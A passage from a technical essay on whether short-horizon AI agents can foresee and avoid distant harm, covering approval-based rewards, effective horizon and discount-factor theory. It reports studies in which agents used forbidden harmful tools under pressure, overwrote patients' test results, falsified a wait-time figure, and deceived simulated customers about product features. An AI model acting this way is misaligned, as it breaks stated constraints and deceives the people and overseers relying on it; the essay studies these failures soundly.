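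*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one, then sent them increasingly urgent messages. Across the models, agents used the harmful tool in 46.9% of scenarios by the time the pressure reached its highest level. With no pressure, OpenAI's o3 used it in about 2% of scenarios. Time was one of six kinds of pressure, and all six made harmful choices more common.

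These figures are limited evidence of how deadlines affect agents. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish the task only by breaking the rules. Messages with closer deadlines also described more serious consequences for delay and came from more senior people, so the results don't isolate the effect of having little time left.

When Jiang and Tang extended a travel-planning test past fifty steps without adding a deadline, agents followed fewer of their constraints. An agent that skips a check late in a run may therefore be reacting to the length of its history rather than the approaching end. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving agents identical histories and changing only how much time they are told is left.

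## Can an agent with a short objective foresee and avoid distant harm?

Hopper, a simulated robot, throws itself forward just before its time limit, and the fall that would follow doesn't reduce its reward. It would dive whether or not it could predict that fall. The usual reply to the argument that short objectives entail neglect starts from this distinction between what an agent can predict and what counts toward its objective. An agent whose objective covers only its next reward might still choose its actions by looking years ahead, if someone rewards it now for the results it foresees.

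### Four combinations of horizons

An agent's objective horizon and its predictive horizon can each be short or long:

| | Short predictive horizon | Long predictive horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Short objective horizon | A plant agent scored until midnight, with forecasts that reach 17 minutes. It does not foresee damage to next season's filters and would lose nothing by it, so it avoids the damage only by luck or habit. | A planner rewarded today for a plan that runs for a year. It can foresee distant harm, and avoids it if today's reward or some rule depends on the forecast. |
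| Long objective horizon | A plant agent with γ very close to 1 and the same 17-minute forecasts. It would give up reward now to save the filters, but it can react only to early signs or to damage it has already met. | An agent that runs the plant for ten years and can predict wear. It avoids harm that costs more than the precaution, but it also has a reason to gather money and access for later. |

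The argument that myopic objectives entail neglect concerns the top row of the table, and the reply depends on the difference between its two cells. The right-hand cell would suit many designers because it offers foresight without the motive to scheme that can come with a long objective.

### Rewarding an action for its long-run value

The AI researcher Richard Ngo stated the reply precisely in 2020, while arguing against myopic training as a safety method. He warned that such training can produce agents that plan far ahead. The same reasoning shows how such an agent could avoid distant harm.

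When an agent's discount factor γ is 0, training reinforces each action only through the next reward. The agent can learn something useful about the long run only if that reward already includes an estimate of how the action will turn out. That estimate must come from an *overseer*, the person, team or model that evaluates the agent's actions. Ngo calls the overseer's scoring rule an approval function, M(s, a), because it scores action a in state s before anyone sees the results.

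Now suppose the overseer sets M to the optimal Q-value, the Q-value for an agent that acts as well as possible after taking action a. The agent gets the most reward by picking the action with the highest Q-value, and to find that action it has to estimate long-run consequences. An agent trained in the ordinary way, on the plant's actual rewards with γ at 0.99, has to make the same estimate, so any planning that helps one agent also helps the other.

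In the earlier dosing example, the Q-values at γ = 0.99 were about 0.2 for the heavy dose and 1 for the normal one. Given the raw rewards, an agent with γ = 0 chooses the heavy dose, which earns 2 points at once. If the overseer instead rewards it with these Q-values, the same agent chooses the normal dose and avoids the clogging, even though the clogging would come more than eight hours after its objective ends.

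The conversion also works in the other direction. Any approval function is the optimal Q-function of some ordinary reward, which Ngo writes as

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This is the definition of the optimal Q-value, rearranged. An action's Q-value is its reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state, so subtracting the second part leaves the reward.

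Suppose an overseer always gives 1 point for careful work and 0.2 for a shortcut, and let γ be 0.9. The equivalent ordinary rewards are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for care and 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 for the shortcut. An agent that is always careful then collects 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which adds up to 1. An agent that takes the shortcut once and is careful ever after gets −0.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.2. Both returns match the overseer's original scores, so the two kinds of training favour the same behaviour. (Ngo adds that the equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with its own training, and that the maximum is hard to compute when there are too many actions to check.)

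*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) gives a related result in which γ does not affect which actions are optimal. The reward for each action is its optimal advantage, which is its Q-value minus the best Q-value available in the same state. The best action always gets 0 and worse ones get negative rewards. Normal dosing, for example, gets 0 and heavy dosing about −0.8. The best return from any state onward is then 0, so no later reward can make up for a bad action now, and the same actions are optimal at γ = 0 and at γ = 0.99.

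Estimated advantages, unlike exact ones, can give a small positive total to a sequence of actions that ends where it began. An agent that counts the far future can then gain by repeating that sequence. Knox and colleagues prefer to take the action with the highest estimated advantage, as an agent with γ = 0 would.

They think something like this already happens in chatbots. Developers fine-tune models such as ChatGPT on people's preferences between replies, and even for long conversations the usual method in effect sets γ to 0. This method may still lead to good long-term outcomes, because people often prefer the better decision over the one with the better immediate result. Their preferences therefore already carry information about what comes later.

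### A chess player that never searches

Chess provides an example. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games. They then trained neural networks to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, a network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score. The largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

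The network learned from examples rather than from reward, but it chooses moves as Ngo's agent would. Training corrected each prediction separately and never credited a move for a game won 40 moves later. All the lookahead was in Stockfish's estimates. The network did not fully match them, and in a tournament among programs it was rated 2299 to Stockfish's 2711. It also could not learn anything the estimates left out. For example, Ruoss and colleagues counted every forced checkmate that Stockfish found as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in two moves and a mate in twenty got the same score.

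Few tasks have an evaluator like the chess engine Stockfish, which can score each move. Ngo made this point about the Go program AlphaGo, whose trainers only had to recognise a won game. If they had needed to score each move in advance, they would have had to understand the advantages of moves that no one had yet played, and Ngo thought this would have delayed the program by years or decades.

### The billion-dollar planner

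However, an overseer may not need to know the best action beforehand if recognising a good proposal is easier than coming up with one. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system can work out a plan and adapt it as circumstances change. The system cares only about the reward the person gives for the steps it has just proposed, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can tell good next steps from bad ones, the system can best get reward today by proposing steps that lead to the billion, so it plans a year ahead even though it has no goal for next year.

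The person therefore has to judge whether a step brings the money closer and whether it is legal and ethical. They also have to notice harms that nobody thought to mention. A plan could be lawful and profitable and still ruin a river in 30 years, and the system would have no reason to drop it unless the person noticed and reduced the reward. Carlsmith hopes that people can catch such harms by reasoning about where a proposal would lead. He also points out that many more plans would leave drinking water unpoisoned next year than would make a billion dollars. If most plans leave the water clean, the person only has to spot the exceptions.

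The weak point is that a planner rewarded for how promising its plans look can favor plans that look better than they are. If an honest plan has a 30% chance of working and appears to have that chance, while a flashier plan has a 10% chance but appears to have a 60% chance, the planner will propose the flashier one. Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that this failure produces plans that look good and don't work, rather than plans for taking over. That is little comfort to someone worried about the river, because a plan that only looks clean may pollute it.

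In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) saw chatbots learn to satisfy simulated customers while leaving them worse off. In their simulated shop, a chatbot knew the features of three products, and a customer played by another language model had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was −1 for a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. When a chatbot was trained on customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below 0. A chatbot trained this way told a customer that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, when none of the three did. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that ratings collected during an interaction can mislead when the consequences arrive later.

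Liang's group largely fixed the problem by simulating the purchase and its outcome, and showing the customer the result before asking for a rating. Utility then rose during training and ended above 0. The reward still came before any real outcome, so it still rewarded a forecast, but the chatbot's sales talk could not influence the simulation that produced the forecast. This was fairly easy to arrange in a shop with a complete table of product features, but nobody has equivalent data for the state of a river in 30 years.

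### Foreseeing a harm and ignoring it

So far the forecasts have mattered because an overseer attached reward to them. Without that reward, foresight may change nothing. If the return counts only rewards received before midnight, a plant agent that can predict the following year ranks its options the same way as one that can't. If a heavy dose scores best, both agents choose it, even though the far-sighted one can predict the damage to the filters.

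Training on daily scores also gives an agent no reason to develop longer forecasts, so in practice how far ahead it can forecast may depend partly on its objective's horizon. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) tested this on a very small scale, by examining whether models do work at one token that helps only with later ones. Models can learn to do this on an artificial task. On ordinary text, most of the computation that helped with later tokens seemed to be a by-product of predicting the current one, though dedicated preparation mattered more in larger models. A language model may well know how filters wear out anyway, because it has learned from text on the subject.

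Experiments with language models suggest that such knowledge often doesn't guide what the models do. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models tasks in which a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety constraints. In one task, a model had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. It overwrote the test results of 25 others after deciding, without evidence, that the results were data entry errors. The share of runs with such violations ranged from 0% to 62.8% across models. When asked to judge their own runs, the models called 247 of the 298 violations unethical.

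A model that identifies a problem afterwards, with the whole record in view, may not have recognised it in time. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoids this difficulty by describing the same situation to a model in two separate calls, once as the person who must act and once as an observer. In one scenario, a hospital clerk can report the true average wait of 38 minutes, or adjust it to 29 and win a bonus that pays for three jobs, including the clerk's own. As an observer, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that the clerk should report 38. As the clerk, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 tries. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, it acted against its own judgement about a fifth of the time.

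Some of that gap may come from the format, since the observer could reason before answering and the actor had to reply with a single letter. Reasoning about the stakes first did make violations less common. Most of the wrongs in these two experiments were immediate, and a forecast of harm decades away seems unlikely to influence a model more than the knowledge that it is falsifying a record right now.

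### How a forecast can change a choice

An agent with a short objective will avoid a distant harm it foresees only if something in the present makes that forecast affect its choice. This could be a reward for foreseen effects, a fixed rule, an instruction, or a character the agent acquired in training.

A reward for foreseen effects works only if the overseer predicts well and the agent can't easily mislead it. The reward must also be large enough to outweigh the agent's immediate gain from causing harm. The heavy dose at the water plant earns 1 point more than the normal dose today. If the overseer subtracts 3 points for every overdose it notices, it must notice more than a third of them to make overdosing the worse choice. An overseer that notices a quarter of them subtracts 0.75 points per overdose on average, so the heavy dose still scores 0.25 points more than the normal one.

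Carlsmith's 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an agent can reject harmful acts without having long-term goals, because a rule can apply to the act itself and not to its outcome. An agent with a rule against lying rejects any action that involves a lie. It would refuse to lie today even if this meant that it would tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to reduce the number of lies in the world. Once the rule has excluded some actions, the agent chooses among the rest on other grounds, which could be entirely short-term.

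The filter on an agent's actions can include a forecast. A plant agent might have to reject any action that it predicts will ruin the membrane within a year. The agent needs the prediction and the rule, but it doesn't need to care about the membrane's condition next year, because being likely to cause the ruin is a property of the action now. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with rules against seizing power or resisting shutdown. Slow damage is harder to put into a rule, because every dose wears the membrane a little and someone has to decide how much wear is too much.

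Carlsmith also describes two general problems with rules. An agent that may not take one harmful route may find a similar one that the rule doesn't cover. For example, a plant agent with a cap on its chemical dose might force more water through the membrane instead. The rule also needs the right weight. If it is absolute, the agent may become obsessed with tiny chances of breaking it, and if it isn't, a large enough gain can override it. The rule itself may also be bad. Reblitz-Richardson tested a separate set of scenarios in which following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning about the stakes still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B toward following the rule.

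Instructions can even get an agent without long-term goals to work toward a long-term result. On Carlsmith's account, an instruction-following agent would check whether each action follows its current instructions. If they tell it to keep the filters sound for ten years, following them today means working toward that, even though the agent doesn't itself value the filters. But someone has to think of giving the instruction, and the agent has to give it enough weight against everything else in its prompt. The prompts used by Li and colleagues stated the constraints that the models then broke.

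The wording of an agent's instructions also makes a large difference. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), agents with an explicit goal had a misalignment rate of 70.3%. Telling them that they were responsible for the outcome lowered the rate to 57.6%, but a utilitarian instruction to maximise overall benefit raised it to 98.7%. The researchers suggest that reasoning about outcomes gave the agents justifications for harm. Asking an agent to weigh all the consequences could therefore make it more likely to cause harm.

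Finally, developers may train a model to have a character that takes foreseen harm seriously even when nothing rewards it for doing so. Results differ greatly between models. In the test by Li and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, while xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest violation rate, 62.8%. Reblitz-Richardson compared two models built from the same Llama 3.1 weights, one by Meta and one by the research institute Ai2. Meta's model acted against its own judgement, while Ai2's showed no detectable gap between judgement and action, so the later training seems to have made the difference.

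Such a character has to persist through any further training on short-term scores, which tends to remove habits that lower those scores. Its influence may also depend on the agent working alone. According to *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), single agents given a business task turned to ethical alternatives. In groups, agents often recognised the ethical problem but added caveats to the unethical plan and let it go ahead.

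### What the reply refutes

The plant agent that earns Q-values is a second counterexample to the claim that myopic objectives entail neglect of long-term consequences. The first is the agent whose only goal is not to press the button. Unlike that agent, the plant agent can avoid distant harm by foreseeing it.

The reply does not show that short-horizon agents will usually be careful. If an agent's current reward doesn't depend on its forecasts of distant harm, and no rule, instruction or habit leads it to avoid that harm, it will cause the harm as readily as an agent that can't predict it. The reply also requires someone to judge long-run effects before they happen. A longer objective would still require this for harms decades away, because no trainer can wait decades to give the reward. But if the agent can foresee a harm that its overseer can't, rewarding it for forecasts the overseer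 approves gives it no reason to avoid the harm or even mention it.

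## How far ahead must an agent search to act well in the long run?

A plant agent could look for the best possible day by trying every sequence of actions on a simulated plant. With only two possible actions at each of its 144 steps, it would have to try about 2 × 10⁴³ sequences. No computer can do this, yet trained agents act well in tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps. Many of these tasks require very little search, even though the agent's objective covers the whole episode.

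### Searching a few steps and guessing the rest

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied a simple algorithm that they call GORP, for Greedy Over Random Policy. It works in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and offers A actions at each one. To choose its first action, GORP goes through four stages:

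1. It lists every possible sequence of k actions, of which there are A^k.
2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes that start with those k actions and continue with random ones until the episode ends. These random continuations are *rollouts*.
3. It averages the total reward of the m episodes.
4. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

GORP then chooses its second action in the same way, starting every episode with the first action it chose, and continues until it has chosen an action for each of the T steps. When k is 1, it estimates each action's Q-value for an agent that acts randomly from then on, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

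The cost is easy to count. GORP makes T choices, and for each it plays A^k × m episodes of T steps, which comes to

T² · A^k · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

steps of experience. Searching deeper raises k, and estimating more precisely raises m, so the exponent combines both kinds of effort. Laidlaw and colleagues define H_k as k + log_A m, where m is the smallest number of rollouts that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy at depth k. The *effective horizon*, H, is the lowest H_k at any depth, so GORP needs T² · A^H steps. In the worst case, any learning algorithm needs roughly T · A^T / 2.

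For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, where the player has three actions, the worst-case figure is about 10²⁵ steps of experience. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that H is at most 10.2, which lowers the figure to about 180 million. Two standard learning algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

GORP runs every rollout to the end of the episode and adds up all the reward, so the effective horizon, despite its name, does not limit which outcomes count.

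### Quick or slow

A small invented problem shows where this kind of search fails. An agent can choose "quick", which earns 1 point and ends the episode, or "slow", which earns nothing and leads to five further choices, each between two options. Only one sequence of those five choices gives a reward, which is 10 points. The best plan is to choose "slow" and then get all five choices right.

A rollout that begins with slow gets all five choices right once in 32 tries, so slow has an average value of 10/32, or about 0.31. An agent that searches one move deep therefore picks quick. An agent that searches three moves deep also tries the first two of the five choices. In one branch, both are right and three are left to chance, so that branch is worth 10/8, or 1.25, and the agent picks slow.

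| Moves searched (k) | Value of the best branch that starts with slow | Rollouts needed per sequence (m) | H_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | no number is enough | infinite |
| 2 | 0.63 | no number is enough | infinite |
| 3 | 1.25 | 7 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 |

The effective horizon is 5, one less than the six moves of the whole problem, so this is a hard case. It would be harder if quick gave 7.5 points, because an agent searching five moves ahead would still value slow at only 5 and would have to search all six. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that problems with this structure exist at every length, with an early reward worth three quarters of the final one.

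Random rollouts reduce the value of the 10 points much as a discount factor of 0.5 would, because each of the five choices halves the chance of getting them. This happens only with rewards that depend on later skill. Suppose that choosing quick gives 1 point and leads to a loss of 10 five steps later, whatever the agent does next. Every rollout that starts with quick then totals −9, so a one-move search with a single rollout is enough to reject it, however long the delay.

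If the agent could prevent the loss by making five correct choices, random rollouts would exaggerate the danger, giving quick a value of about −8.7 when it is worth 1 to an agent that knows which choices to make. Shallow search with random rollouts is therefore good at detecting harm that later choices can't prevent, but too pessimistic about plans that need careful follow-up. This pessimism isn't always safe. A maintenance job that is useful only if every stage goes right has the same structure as the slow option, so an agent with a very long objective might still neglect the job because its search is too shallow.

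Better rollouts reduce the problem. If the agent's rollouts got each choice right 80% of the time, slow would be worth about 3.3 points and one move of search would be enough. GORP can use such a policy in place of the random one. Laidlaw and colleagues started a standard learning algorithm from policies trained on human play or on similar game levels. The effective horizon predicted fairly well how much this changed the amount of experience the algorithm needed.

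### How often a shallow search is enough

To find out how common the easy cases are, the same researchers built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. It has 67 environments from Atari games, 55 from Procgen games, and 33 small grid mazes. The largest have tens of millions of states. The researchers recorded the result of every action in every state, which let them calculate the random policy's Q-values exactly.

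In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest expected return, assuming it acted at random from then on.

Practical methods also succeeded mostly in these environments. PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. In those 15, searching a few steps ahead before the random rollouts was also enough.

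The effective horizon and the results of DQN, another standard algorithm, predicted how much experience PPO needed about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.77 respectively. This means only that the same environments tend to be hard for both PPO and GORP, not that PPO runs GORP internally.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of work. Laidlaw and colleagues had to cut most games short to keep the number of states manageable, and in most of the Atari games a step lasts half a second, so even 200 steps cover less than two minutes. They did try GORP with k = 1 on seven Atari games at close to full length, up to 27,000 steps or half an hour of play. It did better than both PPO and DQN in two games, and better than one of them in three more. But games tend to reward players as they make progress, which helps random rollouts. A task that gives a reward only after a long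 series of correct steps would be much harder for them.

### Adding chance, and language models

GORP relies on returning repeatedly to exactly the same state, which is impossible if the environment is random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). SQIRL also collects episodes that end in random actions, but it trains a neural network to predict the total reward that followed each state and action, rather than averaging repeated visits to one state. It can therefore estimate values for states it has never visited. To search k steps deep, it then updates these predictions k − 1 times, each time adding the reward for an action to the value of the best action after it.

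The definition of the effective horizon changes too. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it becomes the lowest value of

k + log_A(1/Δ²)

over all depths k that give an optimal policy. Here Δ is the smallest gap, in any state, between the value of the best action and that of the next best. If two actions have nearly equal values, the agent needs many rollouts to tell them apart.

The researchers tested this on versions of the BRIDGE environments in which each action had a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and the original GORP 26. SQIRL never searched more than five steps deep. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved and none of those where both failed.

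*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that solve maths problems. Each token the model writes is an action, and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The random policy's Q-value for a token is then the chance that random tokens after it would lead to a correct answer. This chance is tiny, but it is above 0 exactly when a correct answer is still possible. A model that always picks the token with the highest value therefore never rules out a correct answer, so it acts optimally. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan had already proved the same for tasks that reward only reaching a goal. In both cases, there is no smaller reward to draw the agent away from the goal, as the quick option does.

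The training method that He and colleagues built only approximates this theory. It samples answers from the model itself instead of choosing tokens at random, because random tokens would almost never solve a problem. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the best standard method. He and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the greater variety of solutions that the model keeps trying.

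### Late rewards and missing harms

GORP searches only a short way ahead, but its objective is long-term, and its rollouts let later rewards influence the present choice. These results therefore don't show that short-sighted agents in general do well in the long run.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where every correct action immediately gives 1 point. One step of search is enough. If the environment instead gives all the points at the last step, the total reward of each rollout stays the same, so the effective horizon does too. A planner that ignores everything after its own k steps would solve the first version with k = 1, but in the second it would have to search to the end.

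That planner, like Holtman's agent that always plans N steps ahead, has a short objective as well as a shallow search. In 82% of the BRIDGE environments, the effective horizon was smaller than the depth such a planner would need. Predictions of how much experience PPO needed were typically wrong by a factor of about 110,000 when based on that depth, compared with a factor of 31 when based on the effective horizon.

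The BRIDGE version of the game Skiing gives the player only ten steps. The researchers found that they had to let the game run for another 200 frames afterwards, with no input, for the score to reflect the incentives of a longer game. Without those frames, the return would have left out important consequences of the player's actions, and more search within the ten steps could not have fixed this.

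At the water plant, if rollouts ran past midnight, their averages would reflect later harm only if the reward included it. If the reward counted only clean water delivered, the average would be just as high even if a simulated year ended with a ruined river. Laidlaw and colleagues call a policy optimal when it gets the highest possible score in a game, so their results don't cover damage that the score leaves out.

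An agent also can't safely run random rollouts on a real plant, since a few hours of random dosing could do the damage it is supposed to avoid. It would need a simulator, whose errors could mislead the search, or a learned estimate of the value of the state at the end of each searched sequence.

### When discounting costs nothing

An agent that searches perfectly may still choose quick if it discounts heavily. The 10 points from slow arrive five steps after the 1 point from quick, so slow is worth 10 · γ⁵, which is more than 1 only when γ is above about 0.63. At γ = 0.6, slow is worth 0.78, and a deeper search would only confirm that quick is better by the agent's own objective. At γ = 0.9, slow is the right choice, but the agent has to search four moves deep instead of three to discover this, because discounting reduces the value of the three-move branch from 1.25 to about 0.74.

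Every environment with a finite number of states and actions has a threshold for the discount factor γ above which the set of optimal policies stays the same as γ rises toward 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, call the lowest such threshold the *Blackwell discount factor*. Above it, any policy that maximizes the discounted return also gives the highest possible average reward over an unlimited time.

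Above some value of γ, the ranking of policies that assign a fixed action to each state no longer changes. From any starting state, the difference between two such policies' discounted returns is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it equals 0 at only finitely many values of γ unless the policies always tie. The environment has only finitely many such policies, so across all pairs of policies and all starting states, there is a last value of γ at which any two change places.

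Below the threshold, a higher γ doesn't always lead to better choices. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which one option gives 1 point now and another gives 6 points on the next step but loses 8 on the step after. The second is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. An agent with γ = 0.1 cares too little about the future to want the 6 points, and one with γ = 0.9 cares enough to avoid the loss, but one with γ = 0.4 takes the gain and suffers the loss. The researchers also show that the best choice can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises, so making an agent slightly more patient can make it more harmful.

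*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) describes a maze with a puddle in the middle. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, but only half a point per step in the puddle. The best route loses 6.5 points. When the discount factor γ is below about 0.7, the agent prefers to stay in the puddle and loses 11 points.

A designer who knew the threshold could set γ above it, but the threshold is often hard to find. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a value of γ that is safe for any environment of a given size, but it is extremely close to 1. For a deterministic environment with two states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, their formula requires γ to be within about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of 1. The true threshold will usually be much lower, but it is higher when the consequences that matter come later. For the plant agent to refuse the shortcut described earlier, which gains 1 point and causes a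 harm of 100, γ must be above 0.9989 when the harm is 30 days away, and above 0.99999 when it is ten years away.

Very high discount factors also make training unstable. When Tessler and Mannor trained the one-legged robot Hopper with different values of γ, it did best at about 0.99. Lower values kept it from planning far enough ahead, and higher ones made learning too noisy. They had a second system compare the total rewards of past runs and learn a substitute reward, so that an agent maximizing the substitute with heavy discounting would also maximize the original total. This improved Hopper's results at discount factors up to 0.99. Like rewarding a myopic agent with Q-values, this method can include only consequences that somebody has already counted in the total.

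Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, point out that the Blackwell discount factor, converted into steps with 1/(1−γ), closely resembles the effective horizon. (They also show that a lower γ can be better when the agent's model of its environment is inaccurate.) But the two measures can differ widely. The quick-or-slow problem has an effective horizon of 5, while its threshold of 0.63 converts to less than 3 steps. For the shortcut whose harm arrives after 30 days, the threshold converts to about 940 steps, but the effective horizon is 1 if the agent has no other decisions to make, because a single rollout reveals the harm. An agent with γ = 0.99 would take that shortcut however deep it searched, while an agent with no discounting would refuse it after searching one step, as long as its rollouts ran for the full 30 days.

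## When does planning less far ahead prevent harm?

An agent that avoids a shortcut because its rollouts run for 30 days needs a simulator that stays accurate for 4,320 steps. Most agents instead learn a model of their environment from limited data, and the model makes mistakes. An agent with a faulty model can sometimes do better by planning less far ahead, even when its designers judge it by long-term results.

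### How forecasting errors grow

Suppose a model of the water plant predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, and any mistake makes the rest of the forecast wrong. The whole forecast is right about 74% of the time over six steps, 36% over 20 steps, and 0.06% over 144 steps, which is a full day. To get 95% of its 20-step forecasts right, the model would have to predict 99.74% of single steps correctly.

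*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that errors build up in this way because each predicted state becomes part of the input for the next prediction. (A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes.) Some errors fade or cancel, so real forecasts may lose accuracy more slowly than in this example. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a result by Janner and colleagues in which the possible gap between predicted and actual return grows in proportion to both the length of the forecast and the error per step.

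Planning makes errors in an agent's model more harmful, because the agent picks the plan with the best forecast, and that plan may rank first only because the model overrates it. Suppose an agent can choose between a careful plan worth 1 point and 100 other plans worth nothing. Its model independently rates each worthless plan correctly with probability 0.95 and otherwise rates it at 5 points. The chance that it overrates at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so the agent almost always picks a worthless plan. Planning further ahead gives the model more plans to overrate. With two possible actions at each step, there are 64 plans over six steps and about a million over 20.

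Researchers call this "hallucinating value" or planner overfitting. One defence is to consider only plans close to what the agent would normally do. *Back on Track* (2026) does this for robots and reports that it reduces the exploitation of model errors but doesn't eliminate it. Another is to plan less far ahead.

### A bound with two terms

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate two discount factors in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is part of the task and is used to measure how well the agent does. The agent plans with a second discount factor, γ, which the designer can lower. They define the planning loss as the return the agent misses by following its own plan instead of the best policy, measured in the real environment with γ_eval, from the starting state where the difference is largest.

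They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this loss is at most

R · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R / (1 − γ)² · √( ln(2·S·A·P/δ) / (2n) )

Here R is the largest possible reward, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The agent has observed the result of every action in every state n times. P is the number of policies that are optimal at the planning discount factor under at least one model of how states follow one another. The proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and that none are negative.

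The first term is an upper bound on what the agent loses by giving late rewards too little weight. It equals R times the difference between 1/(1−γ_eval) and 1/(1−γ), so it is 0 when the two discount factors match and grows as γ falls.

The term after the plus sign is an upper limit on the loss from errors in the agent's model, and it shrinks as γ falls, partly because P gets smaller. At γ = 0 the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, whatever its model predicts, so only one policy is possible (barring ties) and no modelling error can change it. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some model, so errors can lead the agent to a wider range of policies. With ten states and two actions, P can reach at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

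The factor 1/(1−γ)² has a larger effect. A wrong prediction about the next state matters more when more future reward depends on that state, and the agent relies on these predictions at every step it plans over. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this factor by 100, whereas cutting P from 1,024 to 1 reduces the model-error part by only about 30% in the example below.

The table gives the bound for ten states, two actions, a largest reward of 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, with P set to 1,024 throughout.

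| Planning γ | Loss from underweighting late rewards | Loss from model errors, n = 10,000 | Total | Loss from model errors, n = 1,000,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.05 | 99.1 | 0.005 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.2 | 98.2 | 0.02 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 5.2 | 95.2 | 0.5 | 90.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 522 | 522 | 52 | 52 |

The total is lowest at γ = 0.9 with 10,000 observations of each action, and at γ = 0.99 with a million. A hundred times more data makes the model-error part ten times smaller and leaves the other part unchanged, so the best planning horizon gets longer as the agent learns more.

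The bound is a poor guide to the best setting. No policy here can lose more than 100 points, so a limit of 522 is uninformative and even 95.2 excludes very little. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, for environments of this size, the bound favours the full horizon only when there are more than about 900,000 observations.

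### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. An agent received between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten random actions, built a model by counting what had followed each action, and planned with a γ between 0 and 0.99. The researchers judged every policy with γ_eval at 0.99. The best planning γ averaged only about 0.4 to 0.65, and in almost every environment it tended to rise with more data. As γ increased, the agent's plans always looked better according to its own model, but in the real environment they improved up to a point and then got worse.

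In the random environments, though, each action leads to one of five states by chance, so the effects of a choice soon fade and an agent loses little by ignoring the distant future. It could lose more in a plant where an overdose ruins the filter months later. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari found that features of the rewards and of the environment's dynamics limit how much an agent with an accurate model can lose by planning less far ahead.

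A similar pattern appeared when the agent had an exact simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. In a game about collecting rocks, the best search depth was always intermediate, and it increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

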